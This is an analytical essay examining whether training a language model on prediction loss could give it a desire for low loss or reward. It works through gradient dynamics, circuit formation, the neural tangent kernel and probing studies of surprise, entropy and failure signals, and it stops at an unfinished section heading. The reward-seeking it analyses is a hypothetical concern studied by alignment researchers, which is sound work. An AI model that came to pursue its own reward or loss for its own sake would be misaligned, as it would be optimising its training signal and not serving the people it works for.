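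People draw at least three conclusions from the credit-assignment argument, and they need very different support.

| Conclusion | What it requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on loss does not by definition produce a desire for low loss | One possible predictor that trains on loss and lacks the desire | A proof that every such predictor has the desire |
| Training on loss does not produce the desire by default | Gradient steps strengthen only what helps, and ordinary predictors either lack a loss representation or gain nothing from aiming at low loss | Evidence that ordinary training usually produces the desire |
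| Training on loss cannot produce the desire | Gradient steps never strengthen the desire by accident, and no network ever both represents its loss and gains from aiming to lower it | One training run that produces the desire |

The weakest conclusion needs none of the numbered premises. A predictor could consist of three adjustable scores, one each for "mug", "cup" and "pot", and ignore its input text. Training would move its probabilities toward the frequencies of the three words, which would lower its loss. Nothing in the predictor could represent loss, let alone want it to be low.

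Someone can also accept this conclusion and think the desire is likely. One reviewer praised Turner's essay for attacking the view that reward is an agent's target by definition, but later clarified that they still thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely. Another commenter proposed softening Turner's claim that an agent "won't try to maximize reward" to say that it "won't necessarily" try.

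Concluding that the desire does not arise by default requires facts about real networks and real text. It would be enough to show either that predictors rarely represent their own loss or that aiming at low loss adds nothing to their predictions, provided that gradient steps rarely strengthen things that did not help. If neither could be shown, the argument would give no reason to expect a predictor without the desire. It still would not follow that the desire arises, because the premises state only necessary conditions for it to grow.

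The claim that training cannot produce the desire does not follow from the numbered premises. According to them, the desire grows only under certain conditions. An impossibility proof would also have to show that no network meets those conditions at any point in training, on any text. Turner did not claim impossibility even for reward. In the essay, he accepts that reward can become an agent's target and describes how this could happen to someone who thinks about reward while eating pizza.

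## The first premise: gradients strengthen what already helped

The first premise of the numbered argument is that a gradient step strengthens computations that already helped the network predict. This is false if taken literally. We can use a network with one input and two weights to see why, and to work out what the premise should say instead.

### A path that has contributed nothing

Suppose a signal z passes through two weights, first u and then v, so that the output is v·u·z. The input z is 1, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − output)². By the chain rule,

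gradient on v = −(1 − output) × u × z

gradient on u = −(1 − output) × v × z.

Each gradient contains the remaining error, the input and the other weight.

Let u start at 0.1 and v at 0. The output is 0, so the path has contributed nothing, and deleting it would change no prediction. But the gradient on v is −1 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.1, so a gradient step of size 1 raises v to 0.1. The gradient on u is 0 because v is 0, so u stays at 0.1. On the second step, the remaining error is 0.99, both gradients are −0.099, and both weights rise to 0.199.

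| | u | v | Output | Loss | Gradient on u | Gradient on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.1 |
| After one step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.490 | −0.099 | −0.099 |
| After two steps | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.040 | 0.461 | −0.191 | −0.191 |

After two more steps, the output is 0.52. The path grew from nothing because the gradient measures the effect of a small increase in v. Such an increase would help because a signal was already reaching v.

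If u and v both start at 0, both gradients are 0, however large the error is. Gradient descent therefore never changes either weight, even though u = v = 1 would bring the loss to 0. The first path differed because it was live, meaning that a small change in at least one of its weights would change the output.

A live path can also fail to grow because its signal is unrelated to what the network still gets wrong. Let u be 0.1 and v be 0 again, but let z be 1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half, while the target is always 1. The gradient on v is −0.1 on the first half and +0.1 on the second, so it averages to 0. If chance differences between batches pushed v up to 0.2, the average gradient would be v × u² = 0.002, which would push v back toward 0.

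More accurately, a connection grows, on average, when the path through it is live and the signal it carries is correlated with the network's remaining error, whether or not the path has helped before.

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) build a theory of two-layer networks on the same two conditions. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are close to zero, and define its utility as the average product of its output and the remaining error. A dormant neuron with positive utility grows, and it grows faster the more utility it has. In one of their networks, each neuron is a pair of weights like u and v, with one starting slightly above zero and the other at exactly zero. Every neuron therefore starts with no output and no utility, but its weights quickly shift to a balance that has positive utility, and the neuron starts to grow. If all the weights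 start at zero, the gradient is zero and training never begins.

Engineers routinely rely on the first case when they fine-tune language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a side path through two small matrices, first A and then B. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026) explains that the standard method fills A with random numbers and sets B to zero. The side path adds nothing at first, so fine-tuning starts from the original model, but the side path still learns. If A and B both started at zero, neither would ever change.

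Liao and Yu also split the side path's output during training into a part that runs through A's random starting values and a part that depends on what A has learned. In fine-tuning runs on two Llama models, the first part was larger. They regard it as noise that makes training unstable, and suggest smaller starting values to suppress it. This bears on the premise because B had learned to use a random mixture of activations that had never been useful for anything.

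The corrected premise is about weights, and computations can share weights. A weight that grows because one computation would lower the loss can also strengthen a second computation that uses it, even if the second does slight harm. For example, if the two contribute −0.3 and +0.1 to the weight's gradient, the total is −0.2 and the weight still grows. Training can later correct a harmful side effect through weights that only the second computation uses, but a harmless one may remain. A loss-directed computation could gain some strength this way without ever helping, though side effects alone seem unlikely to assemble something as complicated as a comparison of possible outputs by their expected loss.

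### Outputs the network has never produced

When the argument is about reward, the literal premise has a second source of support because a model can only get a reward for something it does, a limit that does not apply to prediction training.

Suppose the correct output currently has a probability of 0.001. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on its score is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999, so training pushes the score up by 0.999 times the step size. The text supplies the correct output, so this push happens whether or not the network would have chosen it. Now suppose we train the same model with a policy gradient, using a reward of 1 for the correct output and 0 for anything else. Training pushes the score up by the same amount if the model samples the correct output, but not at all if it doesn't.

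| | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Push if the model samples the correct output | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Push if it samples something else | 0.999 | 0 |
| Average push | 0.999 | 0.000999 |

A batch of 100 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no success at all, and then the model learns nothing from it. (A reward of 1/0.001 = 1,000 for the correct output would make the averages equal, as in the equivalence between the two gradients described earlier, but the model would still have to wait for its first success.)

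*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general relation between reinforcement learning and cross-entropy training. If p is the probability of a correct output, ordinary reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p, while cross-entropy training follows the gradient of log p, which is 1/p times the gradient of p. For a single prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction, but at p = 0.001 the cross-entropy gradient is 1,000 times larger.

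The paper also shows what extra samples can do about this. The gradient of log p is an infinite sum,

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …,

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, draws N samples and averages over the successful ones only, which amounts to keeping the first N terms. With 100 samples and p = 0.001, the average gradient is (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰)/0.001, or about 95, times the ordinary one. This is still only a tenth of the cross-entropy gradient. And if no sample succeeds, the MaxRL estimate is zero, as *RL2ML* (2026), which extends the method, also states.

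A policy gradient cannot directly reinforce an output that was never sampled, though it can raise that output's probability indirectly, because the output may share weights with outputs that did earn a reward. This supports Turner's point that a robot that has never pressed its button has never had a button press reinforced. But if a model reasons about its reward even very rarely, reinforcement can strengthen that reasoning, and experiments are needed to determine how fast it grows.

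The premise is weaker for predictors than for the agents it originally described, because a predictor does not have to sample a good output before training can reinforce it. The premise still applies, though, because cross-entropy provides a training signal for every possible output but not for every possible internal computation. A particular internal path still changes only if it is live and carries a signal correlated with the error. A path with u = v = 0 stays at zero under either kind of training.

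### Circuits built from random weights

Christiano raised the obvious objection to the literal premise in a comment on Turner's essay. He asked how GPT-3 came to use the meanings of words if gradient descent can only strengthen what a network already computes, since at some point it presumably had only statistical associations between words. Turner admitted that a reader might wonder how training could produce anything at all, since a new network contains only noise.

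Much of what gradients first strengthen comes from the network's random initial weights. These are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every path in a new network has a slight effect on the output. Researchers have studied in detail how training forms working circuits (groups of weights that carry out a recognizable computation) in such networks.

The best-known circuit of this kind in language models is the induction head. After a text has contained "A B", an induction head predicts "B" the next time "A" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form early in training, in an abrupt phase visible as a bump in the loss curve. This happened in language models of every size with more than one layer. The circuit needs two layers because it has two steps. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds a position where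 that record is "A" and copies the token there. Each step seems useless without the other, so it is hard to see how small improvements could produce the pair.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain how in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer on lists of items, each followed by its label, then repeated one item and asked for its label. In their analysis, every weight started at exactly zero. Unlike in the example with u = v = 0, training could still begin, because the transformer's design lets information through an attention layer even when its weights are zero. The layer gives equal attention to every position it can read, so its output is an average of everything there.

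The three parts of the circuit then grew in a fixed order, starting from the output:

1. The output layer grew first. The average of all the items and labels includes the correct label, so copying a little of this average to the output gives a lower loss than an output of zero. With ten pairs in the list, the correct label makes up only about a twentieth of the average, so the gain is small.
2. The second attention layer grew next. Once the output layer copies whatever attention retrieves, retrieving the right label lowers the loss. The untrained first layer already mixes a faint trace of each item into the position of its label, and the second layer can use this trace to find the label.
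3. The first attention layer grew last. With the other two parts working, there is a strong gradient toward attending only to the item just before each label, which turns the faint trace into a clear one.

Muşat and colleagues proved that the parts emerge in this order if only these three can learn, and that the total time grows with the square of the number of pairs. They also found that the order and timing hardly changed when they held all the other parameters at zero, so the circuit did not depend on the rest of the network. These results come from a simplified transformer and an artificial task, but they answer the puzzle about two useless halves, because each half already did a crude version of its job before training.

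Whether such a circuit forms in practice depends on the text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, and that model size does not matter. Whether they form depends strongly on how often pairs of neighboring tokens repeat in the text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. In terms of the corrected premise, repetition in the text makes the copied token correlate with the remaining error.

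The other classic case is modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, and it became almost perfect on the unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

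Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's final algorithm. The network turns each number into an angle, at five different frequencies, and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles. Removing these five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved performance slightly. They repeated both removals on copies of the network saved earlier in training and found that the angle-adding circuit had been growing steadily before the jump, though accuracy on new pairs did not reflect this growth. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, calls grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely.

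The circuit grew out of patterns already present in the random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network that adds numbers on a clock with 23 hours. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of 11 possible frequencies, none of which helps with addition before training. By the end of training, almost all the weight in each neuron is on one frequency. The paper proves that this is the frequency that starts out strongest and whose phases in the neuron's input and output weights happen to fit best, because it grows exponentially faster than the others.

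A neuron's starting weights can matter more than the data in determining which neuron emerges first. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on networks whose components normally emerge in an order set by the data. Making one neuron's starting weights five times larger caused it to emerge first. Chance also affects which of several mechanisms ends up doing a job. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows a three-layer transformer from 12 random starts and uses the weights that grow together to identify which of three competing induction circuits wins in each run.

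### How long the wait is

A path that starts close to zero can take a long time to grow, depending on how many of its weights are near zero. Suppose u and v both start at one millionth. Each gradient is then about as large as the other weight, so a step of size 1 roughly doubles both, and they approach 1 after about 20 steps. If they start at one trillionth, they still need only about 40 steps. But if the path has three weights in a row, each starting at one millionth, the gradient on each is the product of the other two, or one trillionth, and the path needs about a million steps.

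*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites the general result that, in deep linear networks with uniformly small starting weights, the wait grows as those weights shrink, logarithmically at depth two and as a power law in deeper networks. During this wait, the network can look as though it has stopped learning. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes a predictor that appears frozen between jumps while its next component grows from a tiny size.

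This partly restores the first premise. A desire for low loss would need several parts in series: a representation of the loss, estimates of it for different possible outputs, and a connection from the comparison of those estimates to the output. If all of these start close to zero, gradient descent may take a very long time to build them, and other circuits may remove the remaining error first. If the first two already exist because they are useful for something else, only the connection is missing, and it can grow as quickly as v did in the first example.

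The theory's formal results, though, are mostly about linear or two-layer networks that start with tiny weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still listed proving that training proceeds in such stages from beginning to end, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

### Whether each stage had to pay for itself

The induction-head result suggests that every stage of a circuit must lower the loss when it forms. Parley (2026) tested something close to this in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. Parley trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences in an artificial language whose grammar nests phrases of two or three parts inside one another. Because Parley had written the grammar, Parley could calculate the lowest loss a network could reach with a given amount of grammatical knowledge.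 The test loss fell in steps, and the plateaus between steps matched the calculated values.

On the first flat stretch, a network uses only the two tokens immediately before the missing one. Parley's formula gives a loss of about 1.21, because those two tokens do not determine whether the last three form a single phrase or a two-part phrase has followed the end of another. Detecting that the three tokens before these form a complete phrase almost always removes the ambiguity and lowers the loss to about 0.69. Probes showed that the activations began to represent the symbol for this earlier phrase at the same stage. Symbols for larger and more distant phrases appeared at later stages, together with the drops in loss that depended on them.

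On the whole, then, each stage lowered the loss on its own. But Parley adds in a footnote that identifying the symbol for the earlier phrase does not, by itself, take the loss below the second flat stretch. At that stage, the useful information is that the phrase is complete. Which symbol it stands for becomes useful only when the network also represents its neighbors, but the activations already carried the symbol before then. So some information can appear as a by-product of something that lowers the loss, and be available when a later stage can use it.

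Modular addition also complicates the idea that gradients strengthen a circuit because it reduces error. During the long wait before the jump, the network already answered all its training examples correctly, so a new circuit had very little error left to reduce. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking did not happen without regularization, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports the widely used explanation that the general circuit replaces the memorized answers because it is more efficient under weight decay. This explanation also correctly predicted further effects.

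A circuit can therefore grow because it does the same job with smaller weights, even when it hardly improves the predictions. This is a gap in the numbered argument, because better predictions are the only benefit included in its third premise. If choosing outputs for their expected loss were a very compact way to produce good predictions, weight decay could favor it over an equally accurate alternative. Nobody has shown that it is compact, and it seems more likely to add unnecessary computation, because the network would have to model the text anyway to predict which outputs would get a low loss.

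Gradient descent cannot select for future usefulness, so representations of loss would have to form either because they help at the time or because they are by-products of something else that does.

### Turner's correction

Turner revised the essay on this point in November 2022. Turner originally wrote that agents that do not think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because there would be no reward-related computations for credit assignment to reinforce. In the revised version, Turner accepts that credit assignment could connect an existing prediction that pizza will be rewarding to an existing routine for moving the arm, creating a new motive. This is the case with u = 0.1 and v = 0, where a signal exists but is not connected to the output. Turner now treats this as only one of the ways an agent's values could develop, and thinks the most direct route to a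 reward optimizer is still an agent that already makes decisions for the sake of reward.

In a comment replying to Christiano, Turner called the earlier focus on reinforcing existing computations "imprecise/wrong", though he thought it was probably often close to accurate. He instead wrote that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and in doing so "chisels" circuits into the network.

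Another of Turner's arguments in the same discussion survives the correction. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward for moving right when the exit is on the right, and the same training batch includes cases with a wall on the right. An update that makes "right" more likely in the first case and less likely in the second needs a feature that distinguishes exits from walls, so training will build one. Turner sees no similar pressure to build a feature for the number in the reward register. The layout of the maze is correlated with the agent's remaining errors, and once the network uses the layout, no errors are left for the register to explain. This argument is better than the original because it does not depend on what the agent happened to be thinking, but it does assume that the reward goes to the right moves. If the reward sometimes went to wrong moves, information about how the reward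 works would help explain the remaining errors.

### The neural tangent kernel

In a footnote to the revised essay, Turner defends a softer version of the premise. Turner writes that "reward reinforces existing thoughts" is a claim about how updates depend on the current weights, and that updates more easily build on abstractions the network already has. Turner's example is someone who already runs away from wolves. If a bear then frightens this person, an update can teach them to run from large furry animals in general, because they already have that concept.

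The footnote supports this with the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how far correcting the output on one input also changes the output on another. For every weight, one takes the rate at which the weight changes the output on input x, multiplies it by the rate at which it changes the output on input x′, and adds up the results:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of ∂output(x)/∂w × ∂output(x′)/∂w.

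With squared error, a small gradient step on x′ changes the output on x by the step size times K(x, x′) times the error on x′.

Suppose the kernel is 1 between wolf and wolf, 1 between bear and bear, and 0.8 between wolf and bear, because both animals activate the same features. Any pair of errors on the two animals is the sum of a shared part and a difference. The network learns each part at a speed set by one of the kernel's eigenvalues, which is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for the shared part and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the difference. With a step size of 0.5, one step removes 0.5 × 1.8 = 90% of the shared error but only 10% of the difference. The network therefore learns to run from both animals much faster than it learns to run from only one.

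*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) sets out the general form of this relation between eigenvalues and speed. It also notes that the kernel stays constant throughout training in the limit of an infinitely wide network. The footnote requires the kernel to change in real networks, because with a constant kernel, learning one thing would never make a similar thing easier to learn. The kernel does change in the small example. For the path v·u·z with z = 1, it equals u² + v², which is 0 when both weights are 0, 0.01 at the start, where u = 0.1 and v = 0, and 2 when the path is complete at u = v = 1. The finished path is therefore 200 times easier to adjust than it was at the start.

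Experiments on larger networks support the footnote. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, found that during training the kernel's features line up with a few directions that matter for the task. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the kernel's alignment with the target generally rises during training, though it sometimes slows or reverses, and that it rises more with larger learning rates. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) found the same pattern in particle physics, in networks that estimate how a proton's momentum is divided among its constituents. The directions that were easy for the network to learn came to match the ones that contributed most to the measured quantities.

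None of these studies looked at motives, so they support the footnote's general claim about learning but leave its application to reward or loss untested. The softer claim is also about speed, since a direction with a small eigenvalue is learned slowly, and only one with an eigenvalue of exactly zero can't be learned at all while the kernel stays the same. If a predictor has no abstraction that resembles its own loss, the claim gives a reason to expect loss-directed computation to develop late or not at all. But the claim also implies that this computation would be comparatively easy to learn, if it ever lowered the loss, for a predictor that had already developed such an abstraction to help it model text.

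## The second premise: whether a predictor represents its own loss

According to the second premise, a gradient step can strengthen a desire for low loss only if the network already represents its own loss. At least one large base model does seem to track its past loss, and this affects its predictions.

### Past loss, expected loss and the idea of a loss

A predictor could represent its loss on a token it has already read, its expected loss on the next token, or the general idea of a training loss.

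In the coffee example, the network's surprise if "mug" appears is 1.61, the same number that the training program records as the loss. Before any token appears, there is only an expected loss. If the probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for "mug", "cup" and "pot" are right, the loss averages

0.2 × 1.61 + 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 1.03.

This average is the entropy of the output distribution, which is larger when the network spreads its probability more widely. It matches the real average loss only if the probabilities match the text, so an overconfident network has low entropy but high loss.

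A model gets its concept of training loss from its pretraining text, which includes machine-learning textbooks. It can therefore learn to explain cross-entropy without any access to its own errors, much as a person can explain blood pressure without sensing their own.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) argues that standard training does not let models observe their internal states directly, but that extra training can teach models to report them. Geiping fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, to answer questions such as what probability it had given to the token that followed "cat". The model reported its entropy correctly 54% of the time, against 22% for a lookup table that always gave the most common answer for that token. For the probability of the token that followed, the model scored 36% and the table 26%. The activations therefore held some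 of this information, but the model had not previously been trained to report it.

### Why the coming loss is out of reach

During training, a transformer processes all the positions in a text at once, but a mask stops each position from using later ones. As Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, the output for the first t positions depends only on the first t tokens, so it can serve as a prediction of token t + 1. After "She poured the coffee into the", the network can compute its probabilities for the next token and could estimate their entropy. It can't compute its loss, −ln 0.2, because that depends on the next token, "mug", which isn't among the tokens it can use.

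At the next position, the network receives "mug" as input. It can now use activations from the earlier position to estimate the probability it had assigned to "mug". This is the only probability it needs to estimate its loss, a property of the logarithmic loss that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calls "local".

Even this estimate must be indirect, because a layer can read from earlier positions only what the layers below it computed there. The final probabilities come after the last layer, so no later position can read them. In a network with 80 layers, a surprise signal at layer 21 must be based on a draft prediction from the first 20 layers or on a new estimate made after the token arrived.

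Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found a similar limit when they trained small models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B's reports closely matched the true values. The researchers then changed the neuron's activation while the model was running. For neurons in layer 2, the correlation between the reports and the new values reached 0.86 when the token was close to the question. For neurons in late layers, it was at chance except at the last position. One explanation they offer is that too few layers remain above a late neuron to carry its value to the answer.

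The model had evidently been inferring those late activations from the surrounding text. A predictor could estimate its surprise in the same way. Almost any reader would find "piano" an odd thing to pour coffee into, so a network could mark the word as odd without using its own earlier prediction. This would still help it predict text, but the mark would represent how strange the text is, and only indirectly the network's own loss.

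### A token with a probability of 0.001

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a surprising token such as "piano" should change a predictor's view of the document. Suppose the coffee sentence comes from an ordinary story with probability 0.99 and from surreal fiction with probability 0.01. The next token is "piano" with probability 0.0005 in the ordinary story and 0.05 in the surreal one. A good predictor therefore gives "piano" a probability of

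0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001.

If "piano" appears, the surprise is −ln 0.001 = 6.9. The two terms in the sum are almost equal, so by Bayes' rule a predictor that had given one kind of story a probability near 1 should now give the two kinds about equal probability.

The update improves later predictions on average, though it makes them worse if the story turns out to be ordinary. Suppose the token "sang" has a probability of 0.001 in the ordinary story and 0.1 in the surreal one. A predictor gives "sang" a probability of about 0.05 if it has updated and 0.002 if it has not. If "sang" appears, the predictor's loss is 3.0 with the update and 6.2 without it.

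High surprise does not always call for an update. In a list of names drawn from 1,000 equally likely surnames, every name has a probability of 0.001 and a surprise of 6.9. But the expected loss, or entropy, was also 6.9, so the name reveals nothing unexpected about the document. The excess surprise, which is the surprise minus the entropy, is more useful. It is 0 for the surname and almost 6 for "piano", where the entropy was about 1.

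A predictor could do all this without a separate signal for surprise. To apply Bayes' rule here, it only needs to represent that "piano" is 100 times more likely in surreal fiction than in an ordinary story. But no network can list every kind of document, and unexpectedly high surprise is an easily computed sign that one of its assumptions is wrong. Whether real predictors use such a signal is an empirical question.

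### Surprise inside Llama

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a representation in Llama-3.1-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. They compared the base model with the chat version, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, mainly to learn whether chat models process their own writing differently from other text.

They ran the base model on web text and recorded its activations at layer 21. They sorted the tokens by surprise into twenty equal bins and averaged the activations in each bin. They did the same for the chat model on its own answers, and for several other quantities, including the entropy of the next prediction. For each quantity, the averages formed a curve ordered from low values to high, so surprise and entropy were easy to decode.

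The curve for surprise could still partly reflect how rare the words are. Ruling that out would require comparing the same word in different contexts.

G. and Lindsey next tested how surprise affects the prediction that follows. They took a fixed context, measured the entropy H of the model's output distribution, appended one token and measured the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens from 20 ranks of the distribution, from the most likely down. In one context, for example, they appended "were", then "lived", then "built". With S for the appended token's surprise, the results roughly followed a straight line:

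(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

The slope a measures how strongly excess surprise raises the next entropy. The intercept β is the change in entropy after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. In the coffee example, H is 1.03, so "mug" has a relative excess surprise of (1.61 − 1.03)/1.03 = 0.56, and "cup" has −0.33. If β is 0 and a is positive, the model becomes less certain after "mug" and more certain after "cup".

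The slope was similar for the base model on 50 passages of web text, the chat model on the same kind of text, and the chat model on 20 chat prompts. Pretraining alone therefore seems to produce this response to surprise. The intercept was close to zero on web text but strongly negative with chat formatting, where entropy fell even after a token of ordinary surprise.

This experiment can't show that the model uses an internal surprise signal, because appending a different token also changes the meaning of the text. "Built" may allow more continuations than "were".

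### Pushing the activations

G. and Lindsey tested the signal itself by keeping the text the same and pushing the activations toward the average for a chosen surprise bin, so that they resembled the activations after a more or less surprising token. Pushing toward high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing toward low surprise lowered it. Averages from the base model and the chat model both had this effect. Changing the chat model's representation of entropy in a similar test had almost no effect.

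| | Surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the averages | Base model on web text, and chat model on its own answers | Chat model on its own answers |
| Layers changed | 0 to 39 | 4 to 20 |
| Size of push, relative to the distance from the overall average to the bin | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Change in output entropy | About as large as the bin's own value | 0.04 nats on chat and 0.06 on web text, across bins from 0 to 0.93 |

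Loss and entropy are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the representation of entropy had controlled the output, a push toward a bin one nat higher would have raised the output entropy by about one nat. The push raised the output entropy by 0.011 nats on chat and 0.035 nats on web text.

Damage from tampering with the activations probably does not explain the result for surprise. Such damage might well make a model less certain, but it would be unlikely to make the model more certain when the push is reversed. The contrast with entropy is less secure, because G. and Lindsey changed 40 layers in one test and only 17 in the other. After layer 20, the model still has most of its layers left to recompute its entropy. They also say they do not know how the surprise signal affects the output, and they tested only one family of models.

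*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified "entropy neurons", which do control output entropy, but they are in the last layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons write mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores, and act through the final normalization, which rescales the activations before the network computes the scores. If the rescaling halved the three coffee scores, "cup" would still be the most likely token, but its probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.42 and the entropy would rise from 1.03 to 1.08. When *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) disabled the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the output entropy changed considerably, but the predicted tokens changed little.

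*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, so these neurons form without post-training. But they set the expected loss of the current output, and hardly any computation remains in the last layer that could use this value to choose between outputs.

### What post-training changes

The chat model's representation of surprise on web text points in much the same direction as the base model's. On the chat model's own answers, the curves for surprise and entropy become nearly perpendicular. Post-training therefore seems to keep the signal for ordinary text and add a different arrangement of the two for the model's own writing.

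Post-training also makes chat models much more certain when they continue their own text. The median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text. Because web text is harder to predict, G. and Lindsey had five chat models read each other's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The researchers also followed OLMo-3 32B through its training stages. The base model's entropy was no lower on its own text. After instruction tuning it was lower, but at first only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After preference training, it was lower in other formats too.

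Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, report a similar difference. When asked directly, the chat model could reliably tell its own writing from human writing, but the base model could not. These abilities appear after pretraining, so they are weak evidence of what prediction loss produces by itself.

A chat model also uses more than low surprise to recognize its own writing. In a companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various summaries, some in the voice of a pirate or a librarian. The more its entropy on a text exceeded that of the persona who wrote it, the less often the model said it had written the text (correlation −0.81 across 22 personas). But the model denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence,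 although its entropy on them was very low. G. suggests that the model compares how well possible authors would explain the text, which is Bayes' rule applied to authorship.

When G. and Lindsey asked the chat model whether someone else had written the start of its answer, it did not seem to use the surprise signal. They could reverse its verdict by altering the stored activations for the user's question. The part of this change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. A signal that shapes the model's predictions may therefore go unused when the model reasons explicitly about its own outputs.

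### Signs of coming failure

A model could also anticipate getting a whole task wrong. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict success from the activations of models that had read a problem but not yet begun to answer. On problems from a mathematics contest for school students, they estimated each model's success rate on each problem by sampling many answers. For two Qwen2.5-Math models, the probe's ranking of the problems had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by estimated success rate. A method that used only the words of the question reached 0.47, so the wording carried much of the signal.

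The same activations predicted more accurately how hard students found the problems, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.87, so the probe for success may have picked up human difficulty. In GPT-OSS-20B, though, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, so the activations also held information specific to that model.

The signal weakened when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.6% of problems on a set of mathematics benchmarks at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.0% at its highest. Between the same settings, the chance that the probe ranked a random success above a random failure fell from 0.78 to 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. This may be because the outcome depended more on reasoning the model had not yet done.

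Expected failure differs from expected loss on a token. A model may give high probability to "The" as the first word of its answer and still get the sum wrong, or split its probability between "mug" and "cup" when either would do. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe for difficulty carried information beyond the entropy of the first token.

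*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) tested whether models use such information. It found that less than 1% of the activations in a layer were enough to predict whether the model would solve a problem, and called these "value neurons". Other neurons tracked changes in expected success, such as the change of +0.5 when a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8.

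Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer, whereas zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons in one of those layers hardly changed the model's recall of facts. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The model had also been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, which could have produced its value neurons.

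Evidence from pretrained models is weaker. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) used probes on the first layer of five models to predict which corrupted prompts each model would fail to answer. The probes rated a randomly chosen failure as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen success between 75% and 80% of the time. But the test pooled prompts with different amounts of corruption, so a probe could have done well by measuring how corrupted each prompt was. Detecting corruption doesn't always help predict failure. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), probes tested on chains of arithmetic detected corrupted context almost perfectly but gave no useful information about whether the final answer was right.

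A model can also represent a current failure without representing an upcoming one. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studied models that get stuck repeating themselves. In Apertus and Llama, probes typically raised their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop started. In Mistral, the probes caught 99% of the loops but found no clear sign of them in advance.

### What would show a motive

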